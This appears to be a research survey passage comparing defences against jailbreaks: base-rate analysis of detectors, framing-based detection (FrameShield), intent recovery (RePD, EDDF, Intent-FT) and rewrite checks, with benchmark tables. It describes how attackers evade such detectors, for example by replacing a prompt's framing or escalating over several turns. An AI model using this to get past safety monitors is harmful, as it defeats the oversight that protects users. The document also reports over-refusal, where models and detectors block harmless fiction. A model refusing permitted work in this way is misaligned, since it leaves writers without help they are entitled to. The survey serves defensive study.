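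The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. At the 0.27% rate that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat, 18% of active monitoring's alarms and 73% of the classifier's would be real. At either rate, active monitoring would be a bad way to decide which users to block automatically. It is more reasonable to use it to find leads for analysts, who could group the alarms by template and review each template once.

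Prompt injection detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested two fine-tuned detectors that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. F1 depends on the share of inputs that are attacks, and that share was far higher in the test set than it would be in real traffic. With 999 harmless inputs for every attack, only 7.0% of one detector's alarms and 3.8% of the other's would be real. Even when 2% of cases were attacks, one detector of hijacked agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) raised 12.2 false alarms for every real one.

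### Newer attacks, real traffic and longer conversations

Piet and colleagues' data end in 2023, and their attackers send a single message and know nothing about the detector. Active monitoring depends on Mistral, which is small and not very well aligned. A template may work on Mistral and fail on the model the service runs, or the reverse. Later studies address some of these limits, but none of those discussed here repeats the ten-month test on newer data or reruns active monitoring with a stronger model.

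In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attack prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. They found that psychological manipulation worked better than technical tricks, so human-written persuasion was still a threat in 2025. They did not test how a detector's performance changes over time.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025), which covers 2.2 million conversations, weakly supports slow drift. Users' messages stayed about equally complex over time by measures such as vocabulary and compressibility. But the analysis over time also relies on WildChat, so its data isn't much newer, and attackers can change a template's wording without making it more complex. Creo and colleagues count any conversation with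 toxic text from both sides as a successful jailbreak, whether or not it contains an attack mechanism.

Detectors can perform worse on real traffic than on test data. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the model it was protecting. When they then set thresholds on real prompts, with a target of 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that read internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across 12 families. This is much worse than the 99.7% in Piet and colleagues' main test, but it is consistent with their results on GCG and AutoDAN, where the attacks also differed from the training data.

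Piet and colleagues left out JailbreakHub's harmless prompts because most involved role-play or world-building, which is not how most people use a chatbot. That is reasonable for estimating an average false positive rate, but it excludes many of the users a detector is most likely to block by mistake. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers. The median dedicated jailbreak detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose models asked to judge whether a prompt was harmful. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Active monitoring should do better, since a harmless request usually gets a harmless answer and is ruled out at the first step, but Piet and colleagues did not measure this.

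Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer another way to notice a new attack mechanism. They look at a stream of attack prompts and ask whether any known attack could have produced it. For each prompt *x* and each known attack *k*, they calculate *p*ₖ(*x*), roughly the share of known examples of attack *k* that are at least as unusual for that attack as *x* is. The comparison uses the protected model's internal activity. A low value means that attack *k* is a poor explanation for the prompt. They then average over the last ten prompts and take the best explanation available:

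*C* = minimum over *k* of the average of −log *p*ₖ(*x*)

If *C* stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the system raises an alarm. This method detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding either version to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 increased detection of originally successful attacks by 7 to 10 percentage points. This method needs several prompts from the same source, whereas active monitoring can test a single suspicious prompt. It also assumes that the stream contains only attacks, so a service would first have to separate them from ordinary traffic.

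Attacks spread over several messages remain difficult to detect. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up evidence across turns raised an alarm in 13.8% of 6,000 conversations, although 42.1% of the 6,000 ended in a successful jailbreak.

Tehabsim and colleagues also do not test attackers who adapt to the detector, and neither do Shire and Kim. An attacker facing active monitoring could switch to single-purpose prompts, which the payload test does not catch, though each attack would take more effort.

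## FrameShield: detecting the framing whatever the goal

Active monitoring swaps payloads after a suspicious prompt arrives, which requires up to ten extra answers. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) swap them in advance. They built a corpus that pairs the same framing with many goals and the same goal with many framings, then used it to train FrameShield, a detector that looks only at the framing. FrameShield reads the protected model's internal activity, so it needs no extra answers.

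They write a prompt as

X = S(G, F)

where *G* is the goal (what the user wants), *F* is the framing (how the prompt presents it), and *S* is whatever process turns the two into text. In a jailbreak, the goal is the payload and the framing does the work of the attack mechanism. Unlike *e* ‖ *p*, this notation doesn't require the two parts to occupy separate stretches of text, and it covers harmless prompts too, since every request has some framing. The attacks of interest keep a harmful goal and change only its framing, in fluent prose. PAIR produces many of these, and they contain no odd suffix or well-known template for a filter to spot.

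### Refusal as a weighing of costs and benefits

People respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two phrases report the same fact. Farzam and colleagues suppose that something similar happens in a language model. The goal fixes a task, which has rewards *r* and penalties *b* on several considerations. The framing sets only the weights *ω*(F) on those considerations. The model computes

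Π(X) = ω(F) · (r − b)

and complies if Π(X) exceeds a threshold *U* that it learned in training.

For the chatbot that must not reveal who the murderer is, suppose that doing so scores 3 for helping the reader and −4 for spoiling the book, and that *U* is 0. When asked plainly, the chatbot gives both considerations a weight of 1, gets 3 − 4 = −1, and refuses. A persona with no rule about endings might halve the weight on spoiling the book without changing either score. The total is then 3 − 2 = 1, and the chatbot answers.

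Nobody has measured these weights inside a real model, and if they can be chosen freely enough, the formula could fit almost any pattern of refusals. But its central claim has support. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a model received the same 647 requests at three levels of bluntness and answered 340 in the softest wording, 71 in the middle one and 12 in the bluntest. Llama Guard 3 also missed more of the soft versions, flagging 15% of them and 94% of the blunt ones.

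The assumption that framing does not change a request's harms and benefits is weaker. Schwarz (2026) points out in *The Entanglement Wall* that a request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation and a request to adapt it for an attack can share most of their vocabulary, while the right response depends on role and authorisation. A claim to be authorised is only framing when an attacker writes it, but when it is true it changes how much harm an answer would do.

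A framing can also have several parts. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li split role-play wrappers into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect when the others were present. The formula allows for this because *ω* can depend on the framing in any way, but scoring the parts separately and adding the scores won't give the effect of the whole framing.

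### GoalFrameBench: changing one factor at a time

A detector can learn to tell goal from framing only if the two vary separately in its data. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a corpus in which two-thirds of the data lacks this separation. Every malicious text there sits in one of four wrappers that contain attack wording themselves, and every harmless text sits in a neutral wrapper. A detector could do well on that data using only the wrapper, and the test would not reveal this.

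GoalFrameBench, the corpus behind FrameShield, starts from harmful prompts generated with PAIR and harmless ones from the JailbreakBench collection. For each prompt, Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write up to ten versions that changed only the goal and up to ten that changed only the framing. They made the harmless prompts by putting harmless goals into the framings of harmful ones. In one, a film consultant needs to know how a character protects their work from piracy. In another, a novelist wants a scene in which colleagues plan how to get home safely after drinking.

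This produced 5,286 prompts. Adding each goal in plain words (a "null framing") brought the total to 6,269. These prompts form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 pairs that share a framing.

Swapping the framing sometimes changes the goal too. One harmless goal was to describe how certain cults had indoctrinated people. In the rewritten version, a novelist asks for a chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies and manipulation techniques. This version is still labelled harmless in the corpus, but it is now a request for usable methods rather than a question about the past.

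### Two representations from a frozen model

The next component, ReDAct, is a small network attached to one layer of a frozen model, meaning a model whose own weights stay fixed. One half turns the layer's activity into a goal representation *v_g*, and the other half turns it into a framing representation *v_f*. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from both. Training minimises

L = L_contrast + 0.5 L_orth + L_recon

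The first term pulls together the goal representations of prompts that share a goal and pushes apart those of prompts that don't. It does the same for framings. For a single pair, the loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where *s*⁺ is the similarity within the pair, each *s*⁻ is the similarity to a prompt that does not share the factor, and *τ* is a constant, here 0.1. The second term, L_orth, is the average squared dot product of *v_g* and *v_f*, which penalises the two for pointing in similar directions. L_recon is the decoder's error, and it stops the network from discarding information. Training ReDAct on one layer of Llama-3-8B took about four hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

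Farzam and colleagues checked the separation using η², which measures the share of the variation in a representation that a factor explains, from 0 to 1. Ideally, the goal would explain much of *v_g* and little of *v_f*, and the framing would do the opposite.

| Model | *v_g* explained by goal | *v_g* explained by framing | *v_f* explained by framing | *v_f* explained by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
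| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The goal representation is fairly selective on most models, but the framing representation, the only one FrameShield uses, is not. On Llama-3-8B, the framing explains 22% of the variation in the framing representation and the goal explains 18%. On Mistral-7B, the goal explains slightly more than the framing, although a second table in the same paper gives more favourable figures for Mistral (23% for framing and 19% for goal).

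### Why the two parts don't come apart completely

Farzam and colleagues argue that the representations of goal and framing can't be perfectly separated. If they could, any goal would make a sensible prompt with any framing. Many combinations make no sense, so the representations must keep some information about which goals and framings belong together. Farzam and colleagues also think some overlap is useful, because removing all of it could remove signals that help detection.

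The premise is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that their measure of overlap, the dot product, must stay above zero. Two vectors can have a dot product of zero even when each can be inferred from the other. Suppose a network stores the goal in the first half of its coordinates and the framing in the second half. The dot product is then always zero, even if every goal appears in only one framing. The premise does support the weaker claim that framing is evidence about the goal, so a detector given only the framing will still have some information about what the user wants.

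In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of entanglement. They presented 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals both plainly and inside a jailbreak wrapper, and scored all the prompts with a harmful-intent detector that reads Llama's attention patterns. Judging by their averages, wrapping lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised those of harmless requests by about 0.03. If goal and framing contributed independently to the score, the wrapper would have shifted both groups by the same amount.

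### Flagging framings that are far from harmless ones

FrameShield first computes *v_f* for about 1,200 harmless prompts and records their average and how they vary around it. It rescales the representation so that every direction varies equally, then sets aside the main directions, which together accounted for 80% of the original variation. The score of a new prompt is the squared length of what remains:

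score = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²

Here *z* is the prompt's rescaled framing and PPᵀz is its part along the main directions. A prompt scores high when its framing is unusual in ways that harmless framings seldom are. FrameShield flags prompts scoring above the 95th percentile.

FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last uses the model's final layer, while FrameShield-Crit uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless from 125 harmful calibration prompts, so it needs some labelled attacks.

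The main rival is the detector in *JBShield* (2025), which also reads internal activity but flags a prompt only when it finds both a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept there. The scores on GoalFrameBench, as accuracy / F1, were:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
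| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield-Crit is more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, but the margin ranges from 28 points on Qwen2.5-7B to one point on Llama-3-8B. Its F1 is lower than JBShield's on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. FrameShield-Last also has a lower F1 than JBShield on Mistral-7B, and on Llama-2-7B both its accuracy and its F1 are lower.

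Farzam and colleagues report no false positive rates, which are what a novelist would want to know. It is possible to estimate them. If every score in the table comes from the same test prompts, the scores are consistent with one another only if about half of those prompts were attacks. With accuracy *A* and F1 score *f*, the true and false positive rates are then

T = f(1 − A) / (1 − f) and F = T + 1 − 2A

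For four of the models, this gives the following estimates, which rounding in the published scores could shift by about five points:

| Model | JBShield: attacks caught / harmless flagged | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% / 25% | 68% / 4% | 53% / 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% / 45% | 60% / 2% | 53% / 1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 75% / 49% | 90% / 38% | 87% / 25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% / 40% | 98% / 82% | 75% / 15% |

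On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, FrameShield-Crit seems to gain accuracy by raising very few false alarms and lose F1 by missing nearly half the attacks. FrameShield-Last on Llama-2-7B does the reverse and flags most harmless prompts, although a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag only about 5% of them. The threshold depends on harmless framings following a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which they may not do at that layer.

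On PAIR's original prompts, FrameShield-Last was more accurate than JBShield on six of eight models but had a lower F1 on six, including 0.64 against 0.88 on Mistral-7B. This second comparison deserves less weight because the methods do not appear to have been tested on the same mix of prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy of 0.60 and F1 of 0.75 on Llama-3-8B exactly match a test containing only attacks, where F1 equals 2A/(1 + A) for accuracy A. FrameShield's scores can't come from such a test, because its F1 would then be higher than its accuracy, and it isn't.

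Farzam and colleagues also claim that FrameShield generalises to new goals because it relies on framing alone. To check this, they calibrated it on prompts about some subjects and tested it on others. Compared with its scores on the whole corpus, FrameShield-Crit's accuracy rose on three models and fell on five. The highest whole-corpus score fell furthest, from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B. The held-out subjects may have been harder, but one would also expect such a drop if the framing representation still contains a good deal of information about the goal.

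None of these tests records whether an attack would have worked, which can matter a lot. When Luo and colleagues set their harmful-intent detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the wrapped attacks that failed against Llama but only 14.8% of those that succeeded.

### The cost to harmless fiction

FrameShield's harmless examples include film scripts and novels, so it does not treat all fiction as suspicious. There is good evidence that such examples help. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a detector of harmful requests on plain prompts. It flagged 78% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts when they wrapped these in a jailbreak template. After they added wrapped harmless prompts to the training data, the rate fell to zero, and the detector still caught every wrapped harmful request. They used the examples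 to make their detector ignore the framing, while FrameShield uses its own to learn which framings are normal.

But the harmless prompts in that test used the same templates as the training data. Results on other collections, including BELLS-O, are worse. The strongest detector in *CT0* (2026) caught 96.6% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's test set and wrongly flagged 30 of the 210 harmless ones (14.3%).

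How much this problem affects FrameShield depends on how well its roughly 1,200 harmless prompts represent what people write. GPT-4.1 wrote most of GoalFrameBench by imitating a limited set of seeds. A novelist's rambling notes, or a question to an intergalactic negotiator, could be very different from all of the harmless prompts without being an attack. Farzam and colleagues did not test FrameShield on harmless prompts from real users and did not release the full corpus with the paper.

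Writers already run into other kinds of filters. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 repeatedly rejected four harmless creative prompts as cyber-related violations. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Some models answered only after the testers stated that the content was fictitious. A storyteller can say this honestly, but many of the harmful prompts in GoalFrameBench contain the same assurance, so a framing detector could treat it as evidence of a jailbreak.

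Detectors that target the goal instead could also block these users. Schwarz tested detectors trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, using 70 pairs matched for topic and form. At their original thresholds, the detectors caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. Either kind of detector could block a crime writer who asks about poisons.

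### Attackers who know about the detector

Farzam and colleagues did not test an attacker that adapts to FrameShield. PAIR adapts to the target model, but in this study it received no feedback from FrameShield.

Similar detectors have done badly in such tests. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues optimised attacks against four detectors that read a model's internal activity. None caught more than 28% of the attacks on Llama 2, and none caught any on Vicuna. Their own detector, MTK, still caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna, so this approach can still help against an informed attacker.

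FrameShield may be at a particular disadvantage, though. Bosco and Srinivasan found that an optimised suffix cut their harm detector's detection rate from 100% to zero. They restored it to 100% by giving more weight to the parts of the prompt that looked most harmful, and a suffix optimised against the new version failed. The repair worked because an attacker can add text around the harmful request but cannot remove it. An attacker facing FrameShield can keep the goal and replace the entire framing. Since the harmless examples include novelists and film consultants, some harmful requests will fit framings that FrameShield has been trained to treat as normal. It can then catch them only through whatever trace of the goal remains in *v_f*.

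## RePD and intent analysis: finding the request before judging it

An attacker can change the framing, but the prompt still has to tell the model what the attacker wants. Several defences try to recover that request and judge it without the text around it. A correctly recovered request is usually easy to judge. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) put 100 harmful requests to three models in plain words, and none of the models gave a fully harmful answer.

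The simplest method is Intention Analysis, a 2024 technique that instructs a model to state the essential intention of a prompt before answering it. This works only if the model can already identify the disguised request. Later defences help it do so, for example with a similar attack template, a description of the attacker's strategy or extra training.

### RePD: separating the question with a known template

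Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), in *RePD*, keep a store of known jailbreak templates. The name is short for retrieval-based prompt decomposition, and the method has four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The system finds the stored template *τ* that most resembles the user's prompt.
2. **Build an example.** It puts a random harmful question *μ* into the template, giving a complete jailbreak *F*(*τ*, *μ*), and writes out how this splits back into *τ* and *μ*.
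3. **Show the example.** It places the example beside the user's prompt and tells the model to split the prompt in the same way.
4. **Restate and answer.** The model writes down the question it found, then answers it or refuses.

The publisher's chatbot must not reveal the endings of its detective novels. A reader sends a long passage that casts the chatbot as a narrator with no such rule and asks, near the end, who the murderer is. RePD finds a similar passage in its store, fills it with another forbidden question, such as who stole the necklace in a different book, and uses the result as an example to show the chatbot how to separate the passage from the question. The chatbot splits the reader's message the same way, writes down "Who is the murderer?" and refuses. If a second reader uses the same passage to ask how many books are in the series, the chatbot answers because the recovered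 question is harmless. A detector that looked only for the mechanism would have blocked both messages.

The template helps because any part of the prompt that doesn't match it is probably the payload. If the attacker has encoded the question, the template also shows the model how to decode it.

Wang and colleagues tested RePD on six open models from the Vicuna and Llama 2 families. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, role-play templates from JailbreakChat, translation and an encoding. Two of the baselines were Self-Reminder, which adds instructions to behave responsibly, and paraphrasing, in which GPT rewords the prompt. For four of the models, the attack success rates were:

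| Protected model | Self-Reminder | Paraphrasing | RePD | RePD with two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 92% | 41% | 26% | 6% |
| Vicuna 33B | 42% | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35% | 8% | 4% | 1% |

In the last column, one model extracts the question from the prompt and another answers it. Using two models roughly doubled the running time, but it probably works better because the answering model no longer has to process the attack text.

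RePD also did fairly well against attacks whose templates were missing from the store, which succeeded less than 15% of the time. Some of this protection comes from having the model restate the question, even without an example. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 7B, attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the model only had to state the question first, and 6% when it also saw a retrieved template.

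The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. RePD refused 1% to 6% of harmless prompts, depending on the model, but these were 200 one-sentence questions that GPT-4 wrote about subjects such as geography and history, with no story or persona around them. The paper's introduction also gives an average false positive rate of 8.2%, which is higher than the rate for any single model in the results.

The test against adaptive attackers has a similar problem. Attackers who optimised their prompts against RePD's fixed instructions succeeded 76% of the time on Vicuna 7B. When Wang and colleagues randomly replaced words in those instructions with synonyms, the rate fell to 6%, well below the 26% in the main test. Knowing the defence should not make an attacker less successful, so either the adaptive attacks were weak or the two tests differed in some other way.

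### The essence-driven framework: storing strategies instead of wording

Templates change, so stored copies of their wording go out of date. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present an essence-driven defence framework (EDDF) that instead stores a description of each attack's strategy, called its essence.

To build the store, a language model lists the strategies in each known jailbreak and combines them into a sentence. For a persona prompt, the sentence might mention an amoral character, an instruction to ignore ethical rules and a fixed format for the answer. The sentence should leave out the attacker's request. A further check discards sentences that miss the strategies or repeat the harmful details. An encoder then turns each remaining sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers.

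When a new prompt arrives, the system describes and encodes it in the same way, then compares its vector *a* with each stored vector *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

If any similarity exceeds 0.5, the system retrieves up to five of the closest essences and the jailbreaks they came from. A language model uses these as examples when classifying the new prompt as harmful or not. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the model classifies the prompt without examples.

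EDDF uses the mechanism to find comparable attacks, and a model then judges the whole prompt, without producing a bare request as RePD does. When Xiang and colleagues removed the model's judgment and blocked any prompt that closely matched a stored essence, false positives rose from 2.2% to 36.3%, and attack success rose from 5.7% to 35.4%. Harmless prompts can use the same strategies as attacks, so the strategy alone is a poor basis for judging a prompt.

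The protected model in the main test was Qwen-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba. The known attacks came from Shen and colleagues' collection and from human red-teaming, and the same attacks filled the store. Xiang and colleagues then rewrote these attacks using eight published methods, including ciphers, translation and nested fiction.

| Defence | Success of known attacks | Success of rewritten attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
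|---|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.8% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Intention Analysis | 12.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 16.4% | 36.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.0% | 42.4% | 8.3% |

The harmless prompts make this a better test of over-refusal than RePD's. Some came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, and others were ordinary instructions disguised with jailbreak strategies. Xiang and colleagues think the disguises caused Intention Analysis to misclassify harmless requests as harmful.

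EDDF's low error rates depend on a capable model and well-chosen settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, attack success rose to 25.9% and false positives to 17.2%. With Qwen-Plus, retrieving three or seven examples instead of five raised false positives to 7.6% and 10.2%.

The rewritten attacks all start from prompts in the store, so they test whether EDDF can recognise an old strategy in new words but don't clearly test it on new strategies. Xiang and colleagues say that the framework cannot defend against attacks whose essence is missing from the store. They also ran two adaptive attacks, GPTFuzzer and PAIR, on Vicuna 7B, and neither ever succeeded against EDDF. The GPTFuzzer result is more informative because, without a defence, GPTFuzzer had succeeded 98% of the time and PAIR only 12%.

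### Intent-FT: training a model to state the request

Intent-FT fine-tunes the protected model itself instead of using a store. Yeo and colleagues took 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, each with its plain version. They gave both versions to a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote out the reasoning that leads from the disguised request to the plain one, followed by a refusal. They then trained the protected model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the disguised version alone.

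The training data also included at least 500 harmless prompts, each with a statement of its intent and a normal answer. These statements do not label the request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could commit the model to a wrong response. After training, a marker at the end of every prompt makes the model begin its response by stating the prompt's intent.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The attacks included PAIR, which could make up to 45 attempts at each request, and one that combined a handwritten template with an optimised suffix. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm, and an attack counted as successful only if an answer got the maximum score of 10.

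| Model | Attack | No added defence | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Template and suffix | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Template and suffix | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Template and suffix | 63% | 48% | 0% |

The strict threshold flatters the defence a little. On GPT-4.1-mini, the average harm score under PAIR was still 6.5 out of 10.

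None of these attacks supplied the training examples, so Intent-FT generalises to some extent. But WildJailbreak contains plenty of fiction and personas, which PAIR also uses, so PAIR is a fairly mild test of how Intent-FT handles new mechanisms. The suffix attack differs more from the training examples, but Yeo and colleagues had to weaken its feedback. It normally adjusts the suffix to make an agreeable opening more likely, but a model trained with Intent-FT always opens with the intent, so the attack had to rely on whether the answer contained a refusal phrase. Yeo and colleagues left out ciphers because the undefended models already resisted most of them.

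On 250 XSTest prompts, Intent-FT reduced over-refusal in two of the three models, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no added defence. One prompt was about how to "smash" an exam. The model with Intent-FT correctly interpreted this as doing well, while models with other defences either refused or inferred that the user wanted to cheat.

Another experiment helps to separate failure to recognise a request from failure to refuse it. Yeo and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against the original models and added descriptions of the attacks' intent, written by Intent-FT models. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted nearly all the attacks, and Llama resisted many more than before, so much of their earlier failure came from not recognising the request. The original Qwen model improved less, which suggests that it would comply even when the request was stated plainly.

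### Giving GPT-5 a list of mechanisms

A written description of attack mechanisms can also help a detector that has no store or special training. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues, mostly in Italian, in which the user had jailbroken a small model. They asked it to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attempts without their taxonomy of jailbreak techniques and 78.0% with the taxonomy in its instructions.

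| Result | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Detected both ways | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both ways | 18 |

If the taxonomy made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. So the increase is probably real. However, the test contained no harmless dialogues. A long list of suspicious techniques might simply make GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak, which would also raise false positives.

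Information about attack mechanisms can help a detector find the payload by showing how to read the rest of the prompt. A detector that recognises a persona can look for the task given to the character, and one that recognises an encoding can decode it first. But GPT-5 only had to detect jailbreak attempts, so the experiment does not show that it recovered the requests any better. Even with the taxonomy, it identified only 26% of the broad technique families on average, up from 22%.

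This is difficult partly because attackers combine techniques, and most of the dialogues had more than one label. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), another taxonomy, simplifies this by assigning each single-message attack to the dominant one of 17 mechanisms. That makes benchmark results easier to compare, but a detector needs to recognise every layer that hides the payload.

### When the recovered request is wrong

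Suppose a defence recovers the harmful request in a fraction *r* of attacks and refuses a fraction *h* of those. When recovery fails, it still refuses a fraction *g*. Then

share of attacks stopped = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*g*

If *h* is 98%, *g* is 10% and *r* is 70%, the defence stops about 72% of attacks. Improving *h* to 100% adds only 1.4 percentage points, while improving *r* to 90% adds almost 18.

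The recovered request can be wrong even when it sounds reasonable. If a reader asks the publisher's chatbot for an obituary of the murderer, a careless summary might be "write an obituary for a character". That request breaks no rule, but the obituary the reader asked for would reveal the ending. The model that writes the summary also reads the attacker's text, so whatever misleads the protected model may mislead it too.

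*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses failed extraction as a warning sign. It converts a prompt into a structured outline, rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone, and blocks the prompt if important content is missing from the rebuilt version. A separate check judges the original prompt and can block it independently.

This works very well on requests hidden in code-like structures and badly on fluent role-play. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the attack success rates were:

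| Defence | Code-based attacks | DAN prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 42.8% |
| Rebuilding check only | 0.4% | 42.3% |
| Direct check only | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| Both checks | 0.1% | 24.9% |

A DAN prompt is ordinary prose with a clear request in it, so the system can summarise and rebuild it without losing much. The rebuilding check therefore doesn't flag it. Detection then depends on the direct check, which often misses the harm. With both checks in use, the false positive rate was 2.2% on ordinary instructions and 1.6% on harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

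The model's answer can also reveal the request. *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing it, keeps the passages that match in meaning, and stops the answer if those passages look harmful. An answer about the murderer would match the reader's question more closely than the long passage about a narrator. The method reduced attack success to about 5% or less on the models tested, but the protected model has to start answering first.

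### When the context changes the request

Removing the text around a request can also remove a good reason for making it. Suppose an editor at the publisher asks who the murderer is to check that the back cover does not give it away. Without that explanation, the editor's request is identical to the reader's. If the defence keeps the explanation, any reader can claim to be an editor. The chatbot cannot tell from the text who is really an editor, though the publisher could give editors a separate login.

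*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) tries to reduce the problem by comparing versions of the prompt. One model rewrites the prompt five times in more direct language, with instructions to keep any context that matters and add no new aims. Four small models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10. The system blocks the prompt if any version averages 6 or more, and passes it unchanged if every version averages below 3. Otherwise, it sends one version to the protected model with a warning. This is the riskiest rewrite if the rewrites are riskier on average than the original, and the original if they are not.

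On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SRD-GUARD stopped every attack in a test of 300 harmful requests and three attack methods. Without the rewrites, it stopped 65% on average. SRD-GUARD refused 12% of harmless but sensitive prompts, compared with 38% for Intention Analysis. But in a test with ciphers on a Llama model without safety training, adding a fifth scoring model raised over-refusal from 8% to 32% and cut the share of attacks stopped from 85% to 66%.

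Fiction is difficult for the same reason. In one of Yeo and colleagues' examples, a user requests a detailed account of how a character breaks into a company's network, supposedly for a novel. Intent-FT treats the novel as a disguise, refuses to give the method and offers to help with the plot in other ways. That is sensible if the user wants working instructions. But a novelist who wanted only a convincing scene might get the same refusal, because a one-sentence statement of intent may omit how little technical detail the scene needs.

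### When no single message contains the request

The main tests of RePD, EDDF and Intent-FT use single prompts. In a longer conversation, the harmful purpose may be clear only from several messages together. A defence that examines only the latest message may then correctly extract the request in it and still find nothing to refuse.

Giarrusso and colleagues found that techniques that manipulate the conversation's history, such as gradual escalation, succeeded in 17.2% of the dialogues where people used them. That was the highest rate among their seven families of techniques. When people used no technique, the rate was 6.4%.

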